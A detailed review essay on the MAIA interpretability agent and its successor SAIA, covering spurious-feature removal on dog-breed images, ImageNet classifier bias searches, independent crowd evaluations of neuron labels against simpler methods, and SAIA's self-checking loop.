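As λ grows, more weights become exactly zero, which removes their units. The researchers adjusted λ until 50 units were left. These units best predict the breed in the validation pictures, but the setting does too, so a sand detector was as likely to be selected as a corgi detector.

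### How MAIA sorted the 50 units

MAIA studied each of the 50 units in a separate run, with its usual tools and a new task prompt. The prompt lists the four breeds and defines two labels for MAIA to choose between. A unit is SELECTIVE if it responds to only one breed and does so across five settings: beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow. It is SPURIOUS if it responds to several breeds, to one breed only in certain contexts, or to something other than dogs. Any highlighted region in the masked image counts as a response, even if the activation is low. When in doubt, MAIA should answer SPURIOUS.

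MAIA often tested all four breeds in different settings. If a unit's exemplars all had the same background, MAIA checked whether the unit needed that background. Rott Shaham and colleagues show one unit that MAIA judged selective for a single breed whatever the background, and another that it judged to depend on a link between breed and background.

The activations in the next table are invented, but they show how the test separates such units. Assume that the validation set has corgis only on beaches, so that the exemplars of all three units are 15 corgis on beaches:

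| Generated picture | Corgi unit | Beach unit | Short-leg unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi on a beach | 8.9 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Corgi in snow | 8.1 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Bulldog on a beach | 0.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Dachshund in snow | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Verdict under the prompt | SELECTIVE | SPURIOUS | SPURIOUS |

The verdict on the short-leg unit is odd. Corgis and dachshunds both have short legs, so the unit provides real evidence about the breed on any background. It isn't spurious in the usual sense, but it fails the prompt's test because it responds to two breeds. MAIA rejected 28 of the 50 units, and the researchers don't break these down by reason, so some may have been rejected for reasons unrelated to backgrounds.

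### Test accuracy with each set of units

The researchers fitted a new logistic regression to the 22 units that MAIA kept, this time without the L1 penalty and still on the unbalanced validation pictures. They measured its accuracy on the test pictures, where the pairings differ, and compared it with the accuracy they got by choosing units in other ways. Two of the comparisons, which use MILAN and GPT-4V, come from the version that Rott Shaham and colleagues published at ICML.

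| Units used | How they were chosen | Balanced data | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | original network | no | 73.1 |
| 50 | L1 penalty | no | 77.9 |
| 22 | at random from the 50, average of 100 draws | no | 70.5 ± 5 |
| 22 | stronger L1 penalty | no | 75.7 |
| 23 | MILAN | no | 78.6 |
| 23 | GPT-4V in MILAN's place | no | 69.0 |
| **22** | **MAIA** | **no** | **83.7** |
| 147 | L1 penalty, tuned | yes | 83.0 |
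| 22 | stronger L1 penalty | yes | 86.5 |

MAIA's selection of units beat the original network by 10.6 points. Part of that gain might have come without MAIA, since cutting the network to 50 units with an L1 penalty already added 4.8 points. Cutting further to 22 units without MAIA lowered accuracy, both when the units were drawn at random from the 50 and when a stronger L1 penalty chose them for how well they predicted the breed. In the second case, accuracy fell from 77.9 to 75.7 per cent. On unbalanced pictures, the L1 penalty cannot distinguish a corgi detector from a beach detector.

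If the ±5 is the standard deviation across the 100 random draws, MAIA's result is about 2.6 standard deviations above their average, and very few random sets would do as well. MILAN's result is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the result for the stronger L1 penalty is 1.0 above, so a lucky draw could match either. The random sets are also the fairest control for MAIA, because both were fitted without a penalty. The two unbalanced L1 models kept their penalty, so they differ from MAIA's in the fitting as well as in the choice of units.

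The GPT-4V row helps show whether MAIA's results come from its experiments or its backbone model, which the description scores left unclear. The researchers repeated the task with GPT-4V in MILAN's role, working from precomputed exemplars. GPT-4V did no better than chance selection, while the same model with MAIA's tools gained almost 15 points. This is stronger evidence that the experiments matter than anything in the description tests.

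It also fits the problem, because exemplars in which breed and setting always appear together can't show which of the two a unit depends on. Testing the unit on a picture of a corgi in snow separates them.

Each of these selections is a single result, though, and the 5-point gap between MAIA and MILAN is no larger than the spread among random draws. GPT-4V can give different answers to the same prompt, so a second run of MAIA on the same 50 units would have shown how stable its choices are.

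One strength of the design is that the test images played no part in choosing the 22 units, whereas they did in MILAN's earlier repair of a classifier. MAIA's own judgments determined how many units were chosen.

The last two rows of the table show the accuracy achievable with balanced data. The researchers drew ten balanced sets of 320 pictures, fitted a model to each and averaged the results. In the tuned version, they chose the penalty strength by repeatedly fitting on half of the 320 pictures and checking on the other half. This left a median of 147 units and an accuracy slightly below MAIA's. When they instead raised the penalty until only 22 units remained, accuracy reached 86.5 per cent. MAIA therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the original network and the best balanced model.

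That comparison somewhat favours MAIA. The balanced models had 320 pictures each, about an eighth of the 2,534 on which the researchers fitted MAIA's units. The established version of this repair also combines models trained on several balanced samples, while Rott Shaham and colleagues used only one sample per model. They reasonably wanted to compare MAIA with someone who has a small balanced set, but a person with plenty of balanced data would probably do better than 86.5 per cent.

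### How easy the problem was

The experiment covers one network, trained for one epoch on O2O-Easy, one of the easier splits of Spawrious. Another training run would have produced a different set of 512 units, perhaps with breeds and backgrounds less cleanly separated, and the result might not hold for them.

MAIA also had help from the prompt, which lists the five settings and recommends testing "different dog breeds or background features". The prompt doesn't link any breed to any setting, and the researchers point out that they never specified what the spurious correlations were. MAIA had to find out which units relied on the background, but it didn't have to discover that the background was the cue to look for. In a real audit, the cue could be a watermark, the camera angle or the time of day, and nobody could supply a short list that included it.

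The researchers sensibly included the settings so that MAIA wouldn't judge units on pictures unlike anything the network had seen, such as close-ups or unrelated breeds. However, someone who can write such a list may not need an agent. They could generate 16 pictures for each of the 20 combinations of four breeds and five settings, making 320 in total, the size of the balanced sets that reached 86.5 per cent. The researchers don't test this shortcut, which would be the most natural comparison for MAIA on this dataset.

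The dataset's pictures also suited MAIA. Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated the whole Spawrious dataset, and MAIA makes its test pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.5. These are neighbouring versions of the same model, though Rott Shaham and colleagues stress that they are distinct. A corgi in the snow from MAIA's generator probably looks much like one from the dataset. Most audited models have learned from photographs, which generated pictures match less closely. For a classifier of medical scans, a general-purpose image generator would be a much poorer source of test pictures.

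This kind of repair also requires the spurious information to sit in separate units. MAIA selects whole units to keep or discard, so it can't help if every unit mixes breed with background. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) examined this condition without an agent. It scores each unit by how spurious it appears, keeps the units that look most reliable, and fits a linear classifier to them. With ResNet-50, keeping the best 50 units clearly improved accuracy on the groups of pictures where the classifier did worst, and keeping up to 260 units still helped.

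DINOv2, a later version of DINO, had no distinctive spurious units to remove, probably because its individual units are neither purely spurious nor purely reliable. The researchers also tested the repair after randomly rotating each model's activations, which replaces the units with mixtures of units. The repair worked significantly worse on the rotated ResNet-50, so that model's original units were a meaningful place to look for spurious features. Rotation made much less difference for DINOv2.

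MAIA's repair used a ResNet, the kind of network in which discarding units is most likely to work. On a network like DINOv2, a strict prompt might lead MAIA to reject nearly every unit, and the few that remain might not carry enough information to classify anything. Testing combinations of units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, may solve this problem, but MAIA's experiment didn't include this.

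### Searching an ImageNet class for biases

For the audit, MAIA studied the output of a classifier, ResNet-152, instead of a unit inside it. The researchers connected MAIA's `System` class to the output for one class, such as "tench", a freshwater fish. MAIA could then pass in pictures and read the class score the way it reads a unit's activation.

A classifier computes a raw score *z*, or logit, for every class and converts the logits into probabilities:

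p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe the connected output as a logit but the returned value as a class probability. The difference affects what a low value means. Suppose that a picture of a flagpole has a logit of 8 for "flagpole", and that the exponentials of all the other logits add up to exp(6). The probability is then 0.88. If MAIA adds a school bus to the scene and the other exponentials rise to exp(9), the probability falls to 0.27, although the flagpole's own logit hasn't changed. An agent that reads probabilities could report that the classifier struggles with flagpoles near buses, when the classifier has only found a second object that it can name.

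MAIA's prompt for this task describes two kinds of bias to find. One is a context in which the output is relatively high but covers only part of the class. The other is a scenario in which the output is relatively low even though the object is present. The prompt includes gender, ethnicity, context and breed as suggestions for what to examine. MAIA then forms hypotheses and runs experiments as usual.

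The researchers kept the rule that MAIA should update its hypotheses only when activations rise. The rule suits finding bias even less than it suits describing units, because half of what MAIA looks for is low scores. Suppose most training photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish. MAIA might generate a tench in an angler's hands, one in a river and one on a plate. If the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the two low ones are the evidence of bias, and MAIA would have to ignore the rule to use them.

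Rott Shaham and colleagues illustrate the search with results for a handful of classes. For "flagpole", MAIA found that the classifier behaved uniformly across the pictures it tried. For other classes, it reported settings that lowered the class score or a subset of the class that the classifier preferred. The researchers call the search exploratory and acknowledge that it finds only broad categories of failure. SAIA later made more specific findings, such as CLIP's reliance on classrooms to recognise teachers.

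The prompt tells MAIA to reveal biases, which implies that there are some, so an agent could easily invent one for every class. MAIA's answer for "flagpole" shows that it doesn't always do so.

But the same result might also come from a faulty tool. Testing whether a flagpole classifier relies on the flag requires a picture of a bare pole, which Stable Diffusion sometimes fails to draw. If it draws a flag anyway, the pictures meant to show a pole with and without a flag will get similar scores, and the classifier will appear to have no preference. The researchers don't connect the failed prompt with the flagpole result, so this is only a possibility. Someone could check it quickly by looking at the pictures in the log.

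### Examples without measurements

All the evidence from the bias search is qualitative. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't compare MAIA's findings with the classifier's results on real photographs, and they don't measure how often a reported bias is genuine or how many biases MAIA misses. They also don't compare MAIA with a simpler method, such as asking a language model to guess likely biases from the class name alone.

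The classifier can also be right even when its score drops. If the probability for "tench" falls from 0.95 in an angler's hands to 0.80 in a river, it labels both pictures correctly. The paper's abstract goes further than this evidence when it describes the experiment as "automatically identifying inputs likely to be mis-classified". To support that, the researchers would need to report how often the classifier was wrong on the kinds of pictures MAIA singled out, compared with ordinary pictures of the same class.

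Earlier studies of ImageNet classifiers did produce such numbers, though with much more human work. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) covers all 1,000 classes. For each class, people judged whether each of the five internal features that mattered most to a classifier's decision was part of the object or spurious. They looked at the five pictures from the class that activated each feature most, along with heatmaps of the active region and altered versions of the pictures. They marked 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature as spurious, across 357 classes.

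If ResNet-152 is similar, roughly a third of its classes have at least one prominent spurious feature, and finding nothing for "flagpole" would not be surprising. The comparison is loose because the study's classifier was trained differently. The study's judgements also rest largely on a few top pictures for each feature, so they share some of the weaknesses of exemplars. MAIA could complement the study by generating and editing pictures to test each of the 630 suspected cues directly.

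*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) measures how much a classifier depends on such cues. It compares the classifier's probability for a class on real pictures of that class with its probability on pictures that show the spurious feature but not the object. The score is an AUC, here the chance that the real picture gets the higher probability. One version of ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 across the classes tested. After a repair that targets the spurious features, it reached 0.763 and lost 0.6 per cent of its ordinary test accuracy.

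MAIA could generate the pictures for a test like this, but its prompt directs it to look instead for low scores on pictures that contain the object and high scores that favour part of the class. If ResNet-152 also recognised a tench in a photograph of an angler's empty hands, MAIA would have little reason to generate the picture that reveals it.

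## Independent tests of MAIA against one-pass methods, 2025

The scores given so far for MAIA's neuron descriptions all come from the team that built it, which compared it with only one earlier labelling method, MILAN. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) independently compared MAIA's labels with those of one-pass methods, first using a model as the judge and then crowd workers. The same four researchers, from UC San Diego, later repeated the crowd study with more ratings and published it at CVPR 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*, so the later numbers replace the earlier ones.

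None of the four researchers worked on MAIA, but Oikarinen and Weng created two competing methods, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, and three of the four helped write the paper on a third, Describe-and-Dissect.

### What top images leave out

In earlier human studies of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, raters judged how well a label suited the images that activated a unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put many such tests into one mathematical framework and checked whether each behaves sensibly. The crowd study's main objection to tests on top images, that they measure only recall, comes from that paper.

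Let A be the images that activate a unit strongly and C the images that fit its label. Then

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A| and precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|.

Raters who see only images from A can judge how many of them fit the label, but not the label's precision, which depends on whether other images that fit it also activate the unit. Because A usually contains only 10 or 15 images, the raters also learn nothing about the unit's weaker responses.

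Take an invented unit that responds to all dogs. The dataset has 1,000 photographs, of which 300 show animals and 100 show dogs. Twenty of the dogs are golden retrievers in snow. The unit's activation is 10 on those twenty, 7 on the other 80 dogs and 0 on everything else, so all 15 exemplars are golden retrievers in snow. Three labels then fit every exemplar:

| Label | Images that fit | Top 15 that fit | Correlation over all 1,000 images |
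|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever in snow | 20 | 15 | 0.57 |
| dog | 100 | 15 | 0.99 |
| animal | 300 | 15 | 0.50 |

A rater who saw only the exemplars would probably prefer the most detailed label, "golden retriever in snow". But "dog" scores much higher on the researchers' measure, shown in the last column.

This correlation score compares two lists of numbers that cover the whole dataset. One holds the unit's activation *a* on each image, and the other holds *c*, which is 1 if the image shows the labelled concept and 0 if it doesn't. With N images, means μ and standard deviations σ, the score is

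ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c).

The correlation is 1 if the label predicts the activations perfectly and about 0 if the label is useless. For "golden retriever in snow", the mean activation is 0.76 and the mean of *c* is 0.02. The mean of *a* · *c* is 0.2, so the covariance is 0.2 − 0.76 × 0.02, which is about 0.185. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 2.31 and 0.14, gives 0.57. The label's score is lower because it leaves out 80 dogs, and the score for "animal" is lower because it includes 200 animals that don't activate the unit.

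### Choosing the images and pooling the raters

This score is difficult to obtain because someone has to judge whether each image shows the concept. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label with 15 images at a time and ticked the ones that matched, at a cost of 0.4 cents per image rated. Having three people rate each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for a single label would therefore cost about $600.

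A small random sample doesn't work, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a bow tie, a random sample of 180 images has an 84 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

The researchers used importance sampling instead, which draws informative images more often and corrects for this by weighting each image in inverse proportion to its sampling probability. An image is most informative about the correlation if its activation is far from average and the concept is clearly present. The true *c* is unknown beforehand, so the researchers estimated it with SigLIP, the CLIP-like model that also supplies concepts for Linear Explanations. Four fifths of the sampling probability follows these estimates and one fifth is spread evenly over the dataset.

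According to *Beyond Top Activations*, the same accuracy takes about 13 times fewer images, though the saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with known labels and 180 images per unit, the researchers measured how far the estimated correlation was from the true one. For the roughly half of units where SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, the average error dropped from 68 to 9 per cent. For the tenth of units where SigLIP was close to guessing, the error was still 27 per cent.

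The raters also made mistakes, about 23 per cent of the time in a trial with known answers. At that error rate, false ticks far outnumber true ones when a concept is rare. If people rated all 50,000 images for bow ties, they would wrongly tick about 11,500 and correctly tick only 38.

The usual remedy is a majority vote. The researchers used Bayes' rule, which also takes into account how likely the concept was before anyone looked. If raters err with probability η, and *k* out of *m* tick the image, the probability that the concept is really there is

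P(present | ratings) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ],

where π is the prior probability. Suppose two of three raters tick an image. A majority vote counts the concept as present. With a prior of 5 per cent, Bayes' rule makes it only 15 per cent likely, and three ticks out of three raise that to 66 per cent. The researchers ran the analysis once with this flat 5 per cent prior, which relies on the ratings, and once with SigLIP's own estimate as the prior. If SigLIP is 90 per cent sure, two ticks out of three become 97 per cent.

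The final study covered 100 random units in the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 in the last layer of a ViT, both trained on ImageNet. Five methods labelled each unit, giving 1,000 labels at $2.16 each, and three people rated 180 images for each label. The researchers expected the estimate for a single label to be off by 20 to 25 per cent, so the averages over 100 units are much more reliable than any one score.

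### The test without people

Rating every method would have cost too much, so the researchers first ran an automated version that used SigLIP to determine whether each of 10,000 images showed the concept. The table gives the average correlations for methods that return a single phrase. Linear Explanations appears twice, once with concepts from ImageNet's class labels and once with concepts that SigLIP detects.

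| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear Explanations (class labels) | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

MAIA beat MILAN on both networks, which agrees with the results of Rott Shaham and colleagues. But MILAN came last, behind even Network Dissection from 2017, so it was easy to beat. CLIP-Dissect beat MAIA on both networks.

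MAIA's scores have larger standard errors (0.009 and 0.021) than those of the other methods in the table because they cover only 100 units per network. The other methods labelled every unit, 2,048 in the ResNet layer and 3,072 in the ViT layer. The gap of 0.131 between MAIA and MILAN on the ViT is also partly an artefact of the test setup. MILAN and Network Dissection need an activation map, but these ViT units give one number per image. The researchers copied that number into every position of a grid, so no region stood out.

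A bigger problem is that the winning version of Linear Explanations took its concepts from the same SigLIP model that judged the labels, according to the appendix of *Beyond Top Activations*. If that model mistakes wolves for huskies, the mistake affects both the label and its score. In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng had used a different SigLIP model for scoring to avoid this. The version of Linear Explanations built from class labels doesn't have the problem, and it still beat MAIA on both networks, though it fell behind CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the ResNet.

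Linear Explanations scored considerably higher when its explanations could be longer. The SigLIP version's score rose from 0.241 to 0.377 on the ResNet, using an average of 4.7 concepts per unit, and from 0.297 to 0.349 on the ViT, using only 1.8. So a single phrase seems to miss much of what the ResNet units do, whichever method writes it.

### The human study

The five best methods went on to the crowd study. These are the average correlations with SigLIP's estimate as the prior, followed by each method's average over all three ways of pooling the ratings:

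| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | Average | All ways of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.149 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.115 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.087 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.093 |

MAIA came fourth with the SigLIP prior and last on both networks with the flat prior or a simple majority vote. In the first version of the study, which had 90 images and two raters per label, MAIA came third with 0.125, ahead of INVERT at 0.122 and Describe-and-Dissect at 0.120. The standard errors, about 0.01 on the ResNet and up to 0.02 on the ViT, are too large to settle the order of the last three methods.

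Linear Explanations is clearly ahead of MAIA, with p-values of at most 0.006 across both networks and both priors. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain. The p-values are 0.002 and 0.004 with the SigLIP prior, but 0.06 and 0.43 with the flat prior. SigLIP is again used in both the explanation method and the evaluation, and its prior favors concepts that SigLIP detects in an image. Replacing SigLIP with the newer SigLIP 2 gave nearly the same results, but the two models are related and may have similar blind spots.

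The researchers found some support in a test without raters. For each class in three other image collections, they found the ResNet unit whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well that unit's activation picked out the class. On CIFAR-10, a collection with ten everyday classes, the average AUC was 0.787 for Linear Explanations, 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 for INVERT and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. The test didn't include MAIA, which had labels for only 100 of the 2,048 units and would have had few to choose from.

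None of the scores is high. The researchers found no ResNet unit that any label described very well, probably because the units respond to many images and to unrelated things. Unit 108 activates for both trains and invertebrates, so a label that correctly describes only half of its behaviour still scores poorly. Some ViT units were much more selective. One responds almost only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats, and a few such units had correlations above 0.5.

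The ratings were also noisy. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 on the ResNet labels and 0.19 on the ViT labels. Three of the researchers rated a sample from the earlier trial and reached 0.77. Careless workers and unclear labels both contribute to that difference.

### Why simpler methods did better

One of the researchers' two explanations is that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect focus on images with very high activations and so write labels that are too specific, such as "golden retriever in snow" (an invented example). Only Linear Explanations, of the methods in the crowd study, was fitted to the full range of activations.

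That can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect uses only the top 100 images and came second. CLIP-Dissect has to pick a label from a list, so it can't write a long phrase, and a short, common word like "dog" will often cover the weaker responses by accident. If this is right, MAIA's freedom to write detailed descriptions hurt it at least as much as the images it looked at. The researchers also point out that their crowd workers had no special knowledge, which could favour simple labels over precise ones.

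Their other explanation is that MAIA was inconsistent. Sometimes it wrote the best label of all, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for ResNet unit 1126. At other times it missed the concept or returned the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which probably scores around zero because nobody can tell which images match it.

The published numbers only partly support this explanation. If MAIA's quality varied much more from unit to unit, its average would have a larger standard error than the others. On the ResNet, MAIA, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations all have a standard error of 0.008. MAIA's scores do vary more relative to their lower average, but the table would look much the same if MAIA simply scored lower on most units.

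The researchers list other limits. They tested only late layers of two ImageNet classifiers. Network Dissection might do better on early layers or on a network trained on images of places, which Broden's vocabulary matches better. MAIA might do better on the features of a sparse autoencoder. These tend to have one meaning each, so the images that activate a feature most strongly are more representative of the other images that activate it. The study also examined only what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the network's output.

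### How this fits with MAIA's own evaluation

MAIA came close to human experts in its developers' tests but lost here to a method that picks words from a list. These results are consistent because the two evaluations give high scores to different labels.

The predictive evaluation tests whether pictures made to fit a label activate the unit strongly. For the invented dog unit, pictures for "golden retriever in snow" would average 10, while pictures for "dog" would average between 7 and 10, depending on the breeds and settings. Neutral pictures of buses and flowers would score 0 for both labels. The narrower label would therefore score higher, even though it describes the unit less accurately. The test with ImageNet photographs also favors narrow labels, because the correct set always consisted of strongly activating pictures.

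MAIA is also prompted to identify only what activates a unit most, so the crowd study scored it on a different task. The study's criticism is still fair if people use MAIA's labels to predict how a unit will respond to ordinary images, which is the natural way to read them.

An obvious experiment would be to tell MAIA to describe the whole range and return exemplars from several levels of activation. The researchers list only one change to MAIA, a newer backbone (GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V), so the study can't show whether a different prompt would have closed the gap. It also didn't include human experts. The experts in MAIA's own evaluation worked from the same prompt, and their labels might well have had the same fault.

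The correlation score can also miss what MAIA does best, which is using experiments to separate features that appear together. If every bow tie in a dataset is on a dog, the labels "bow tie" and "dog in a bow tie" have the same correlation, so an agent gets no credit for finding the right one by experiment. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are varied enough to separate many such pairs, but any score computed on a fixed dataset favours methods that learn from a fixed dataset. MAIA's experiments helped far more in the dog-breed repair, where breed and background always appeared together, than they did here.

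### Cost, failed runs and open models

Despite its lower score, MAIA also cost much more and took longer to run. At the prices the researchers paid, about $65 per 100 ResNet units and $116 per 100 ViT units, labelling the full layers would cost roughly $1,300 and $3,600. They estimate that labelling the whole ResNet layer on one graphics card would take MAIA about 255 hours, or seven and a half minutes per unit. The same job would take Describe-and-Dissect about 55 hours, Linear Explanations, INVERT and MILAN about one hour each, and CLIP-Dissect five minutes.

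The costs include failed runs. About 10 of the 100 ResNet units and 20 of the 100 ViT units got no description on the first attempt, so the researchers ran MAIA on them again. They mention no second run for units that MAIA labeled incorrectly, since a wrong label, unlike a missing one, doesn't show that a rerun is needed.

A free backbone would remove most of the cost, so the researchers tried three open vision-language models: Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters), LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion) and CogVLM2 (19 billion). None worked. The models wrote code that didn't run, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time. The researchers suspect that these models were trained mainly to answer questions about a single image. Rott Shaham and colleagues had similar problems with LLaVA-Next a year earlier.

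Open models have improved since then, and by October 2026 at least one project had adapted MAIA for them. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label the concepts in a classifier that decides from a list of nameable features. It includes a shortened prompt for vision-language models that run locally and can hold about 32,000 tokens of text and images. The prompt reduces MAIA's list of functions to a few lines, and the model receives the exemplars at the start. The prompt recommends one to three pictures or edits per program, and after 25 rounds another prompt instructs the model to conclude.

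The prompt also forbids the model from importing or redefining the `system` and `tools` objects, presumably because weaker models tend to do so. The editing tool now accepts existing images, so the agent can alter a real exemplar, whereas the original tool generated its own starting picture. This change could matter for any backbone. We can't judge the quality of the resulting labels from the prompt alone.

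### Does more autonomy help?

Researchers have also tested whether running experiments helps an agent explain language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), including Rott Shaham and Torralba of the MAIA team, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task such as completing an acronym. The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, the same model answered once from a fixed set of results. On six tasks that people had already analysed, the two methods agreed with the published explanations about equally well.

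Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison itself. Some published explanations were doubtful. One attention head was labelled a "previous-token head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of 150 text samples. Claude could also recite one of the circuits from memory, down to the individual heads. When the researchers mixed scrambled experimental results for that circuit into the real ones, both versions got clearly worse only once the scrambled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture. Scores also varied a good deal from run to run.

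Not all of this applies to vision. Memorisation is a minor worry for MAIA, because nobody has published descriptions of 300 random units in ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP that GPT-4V could have learned. It would matter in a test on well-known units, such as the InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and car fronts. As a remedy, the researchers propose scoring a grouping of components by swapping their weights and checking whether the model's output changes. This method applies to attention heads and would have to be redesigned for the channels of a convolutional network.

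The rest carries over well. Human descriptions are an unreliable standard for vision units too, as the low agreement in MILANNOTATIONS showed, and matching experts means less if the experts missed half of what a unit does. Run-to-run variation deserves at least as much attention, since one in five ViT units got no description the first time. The one-shot baseline is the most useful idea to borrow. On ResNet-152, MAIA limited to exemplars had already scored as well as MAIA with generated images, but the crowd study has no version of GPT-4o that answers directly from the exemplars. Without one, it is unclear how much of MAIA's low score comes from its experiments, its prompt or its backbone.

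## SAIA, the agent that checks its own conclusions, late 2025

MAIA decided when it had done enough experiments and sometimes stopped after one striking picture. Its successor, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA), has to test its conclusion on new pictures before it stops. Li and colleagues, including Rott Shaham, Andreas and Torralba from the MAIA team, presented SAIA at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

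SAIA has a narrower job than MAIA. It takes a subject model and an object that the model should recognise, such as a vase, and looks for attribute reliance, such as a vase classifier's dependence on flowers. It doesn't describe units inside a network, as MAIA does. MAIA had also searched for attribute reliance, but as a side experiment that produced only examples. Li and colleagues built 130 test models with known reliances to measure how well SAIA does.

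### Changes to MAIA's tools

Like MAIA, SAIA writes Python programs that find, generate, edit and summarise images. It is built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and generates images with FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs.

MAIA had to put each program inside a separate function, while SAIA can reuse variables from earlier programs, such as a picture it made several steps before. Its editing tool also accepts existing pictures, so SAIA can change a real exemplar from day to night.

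GPT-4o writes the neutral descriptions and summaries of images, whereas MAIA used a second instance of its own backbone for this. Claude and GPT-4o probably make fewer of the same visual mistakes than two instances of one model would.

The task prompt instructs SAIA to reveal biases and suggests four kinds: settings, demographic differences, technical factors such as lighting and angle, and spurious correlations. It includes two sample answers, which describe a dog classifier biased toward white dogs and a surfboard classifier biased toward beaches. Li and colleagues dropped MAIA's rule of updating hypotheses only when scores rise, so SAIA can learn as much from low scores as from high ones.

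### Testing the conclusion on new pictures

When SAIA reaches a conclusion, it enters what Li and colleagues call the self-reflection stage:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes 20 prompts for pictures of the object. Ten include the attribute and should score high, and ten leave it out and should score low. Everything else in the pictures varies.
2. FLUX.1-dev draws the pictures, and the subject model scores them.
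3. The software compares the average scores of the two groups. If they differ by more than a threshold, which the researchers set by trial, SAIA stops and returns its conclusion.
4. If they don't, SAIA receives the pictures and scores, writes new hypotheses and starts another round of experiments.

The paper is inconsistent about the models in this stage. In the main text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the prompts and FLUX.1-dev generates the images, but the appendix lists GPT-4o as the prompt writer and DALL-E 3 as the generator "used for the evaluation", which may refer to the final scoring.

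After a failed check, SAIA reviews 30 pictures, made up of the 20 new ones and the 10 highest-scoring real photographs. The instructions attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier for SAIA to abandon. SAIA has to group the high-scoring pictures from both sets, including any that should have scored low, and look for what they share.

The poster by Li and colleagues shows a run on a suit classifier. SAIA tested black suits, which scored between 0.22 and 0.75, and corporate settings, which scored between 0.39 and 0.83. It concluded that the model relied on corporate settings. But when it checked this conclusion, some corporate pictures scored low and others scored high. SAIA then tried suits seen from a 45-degree angle, compared men with women, and concluded that the model relied on a man wearing the suit. It stopped after the next check, in which the high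 group's sample pictures scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and the low group's scored 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

The first conclusion, "corporate settings", was wrong because men in suits are common in offices. MAIA could easily have stopped there, since it had no step that would produce images of men in suits outside an office.

SAIA also uses the check to refine a conclusion that is only roughly right. For a teddy-bear classifier, it first concluded that the model relied on educational settings. The check showed the highest scores for children playing with the bear, and only moderate scores for classrooms without people. SAIA then changed its hypothesis to child interaction.

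Li and colleagues allow at most ten rounds, each with experiments followed by a check. Most runs end after two to four rounds. If no conclusion passes in ten rounds, SAIA returns the conclusion that best matched the model's behaviour, usually the latest. A round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card, and ten rounds cost about $3 in fees.

### 130 models with a known reliance

Each test model combines two existing models. Grounding DINO, the detector behind MAIA's synthetic neurons, scores the target object. A second model then checks for the attribute. This is usually SigLIP, which compares the picture with a text such as "a red bus". For the age or gender of people in the picture, it is FairFace, a face classifier. If D(x) is the detector's score for picture *x*, the test model returns

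- a random number between 0 and 0.1, if the object is missing
- D(x), if both the object and the attribute are present
- (1 − α) · D(x), if the object is present without the attribute.

The discount factor α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strong the reliance is. A bus that scores 0.8 in red scores 0.08 in any other colour when α = 0.9, and 0.4 when α = 0.5.

The formula comes from the poster because the paper's descriptions of α are inconsistent. The main text describes multiplying the score by α, which would make α = 0.9 a mild discount, but it also describes higher values as stronger reliance and 0.9 as the harsh setting. An appendix describes α = 1 as no discount, but accuracy there collapses when α exceeds 0.5. The poster's formula fits all of these descriptions except the multiplication by α and the remark about α = 1.

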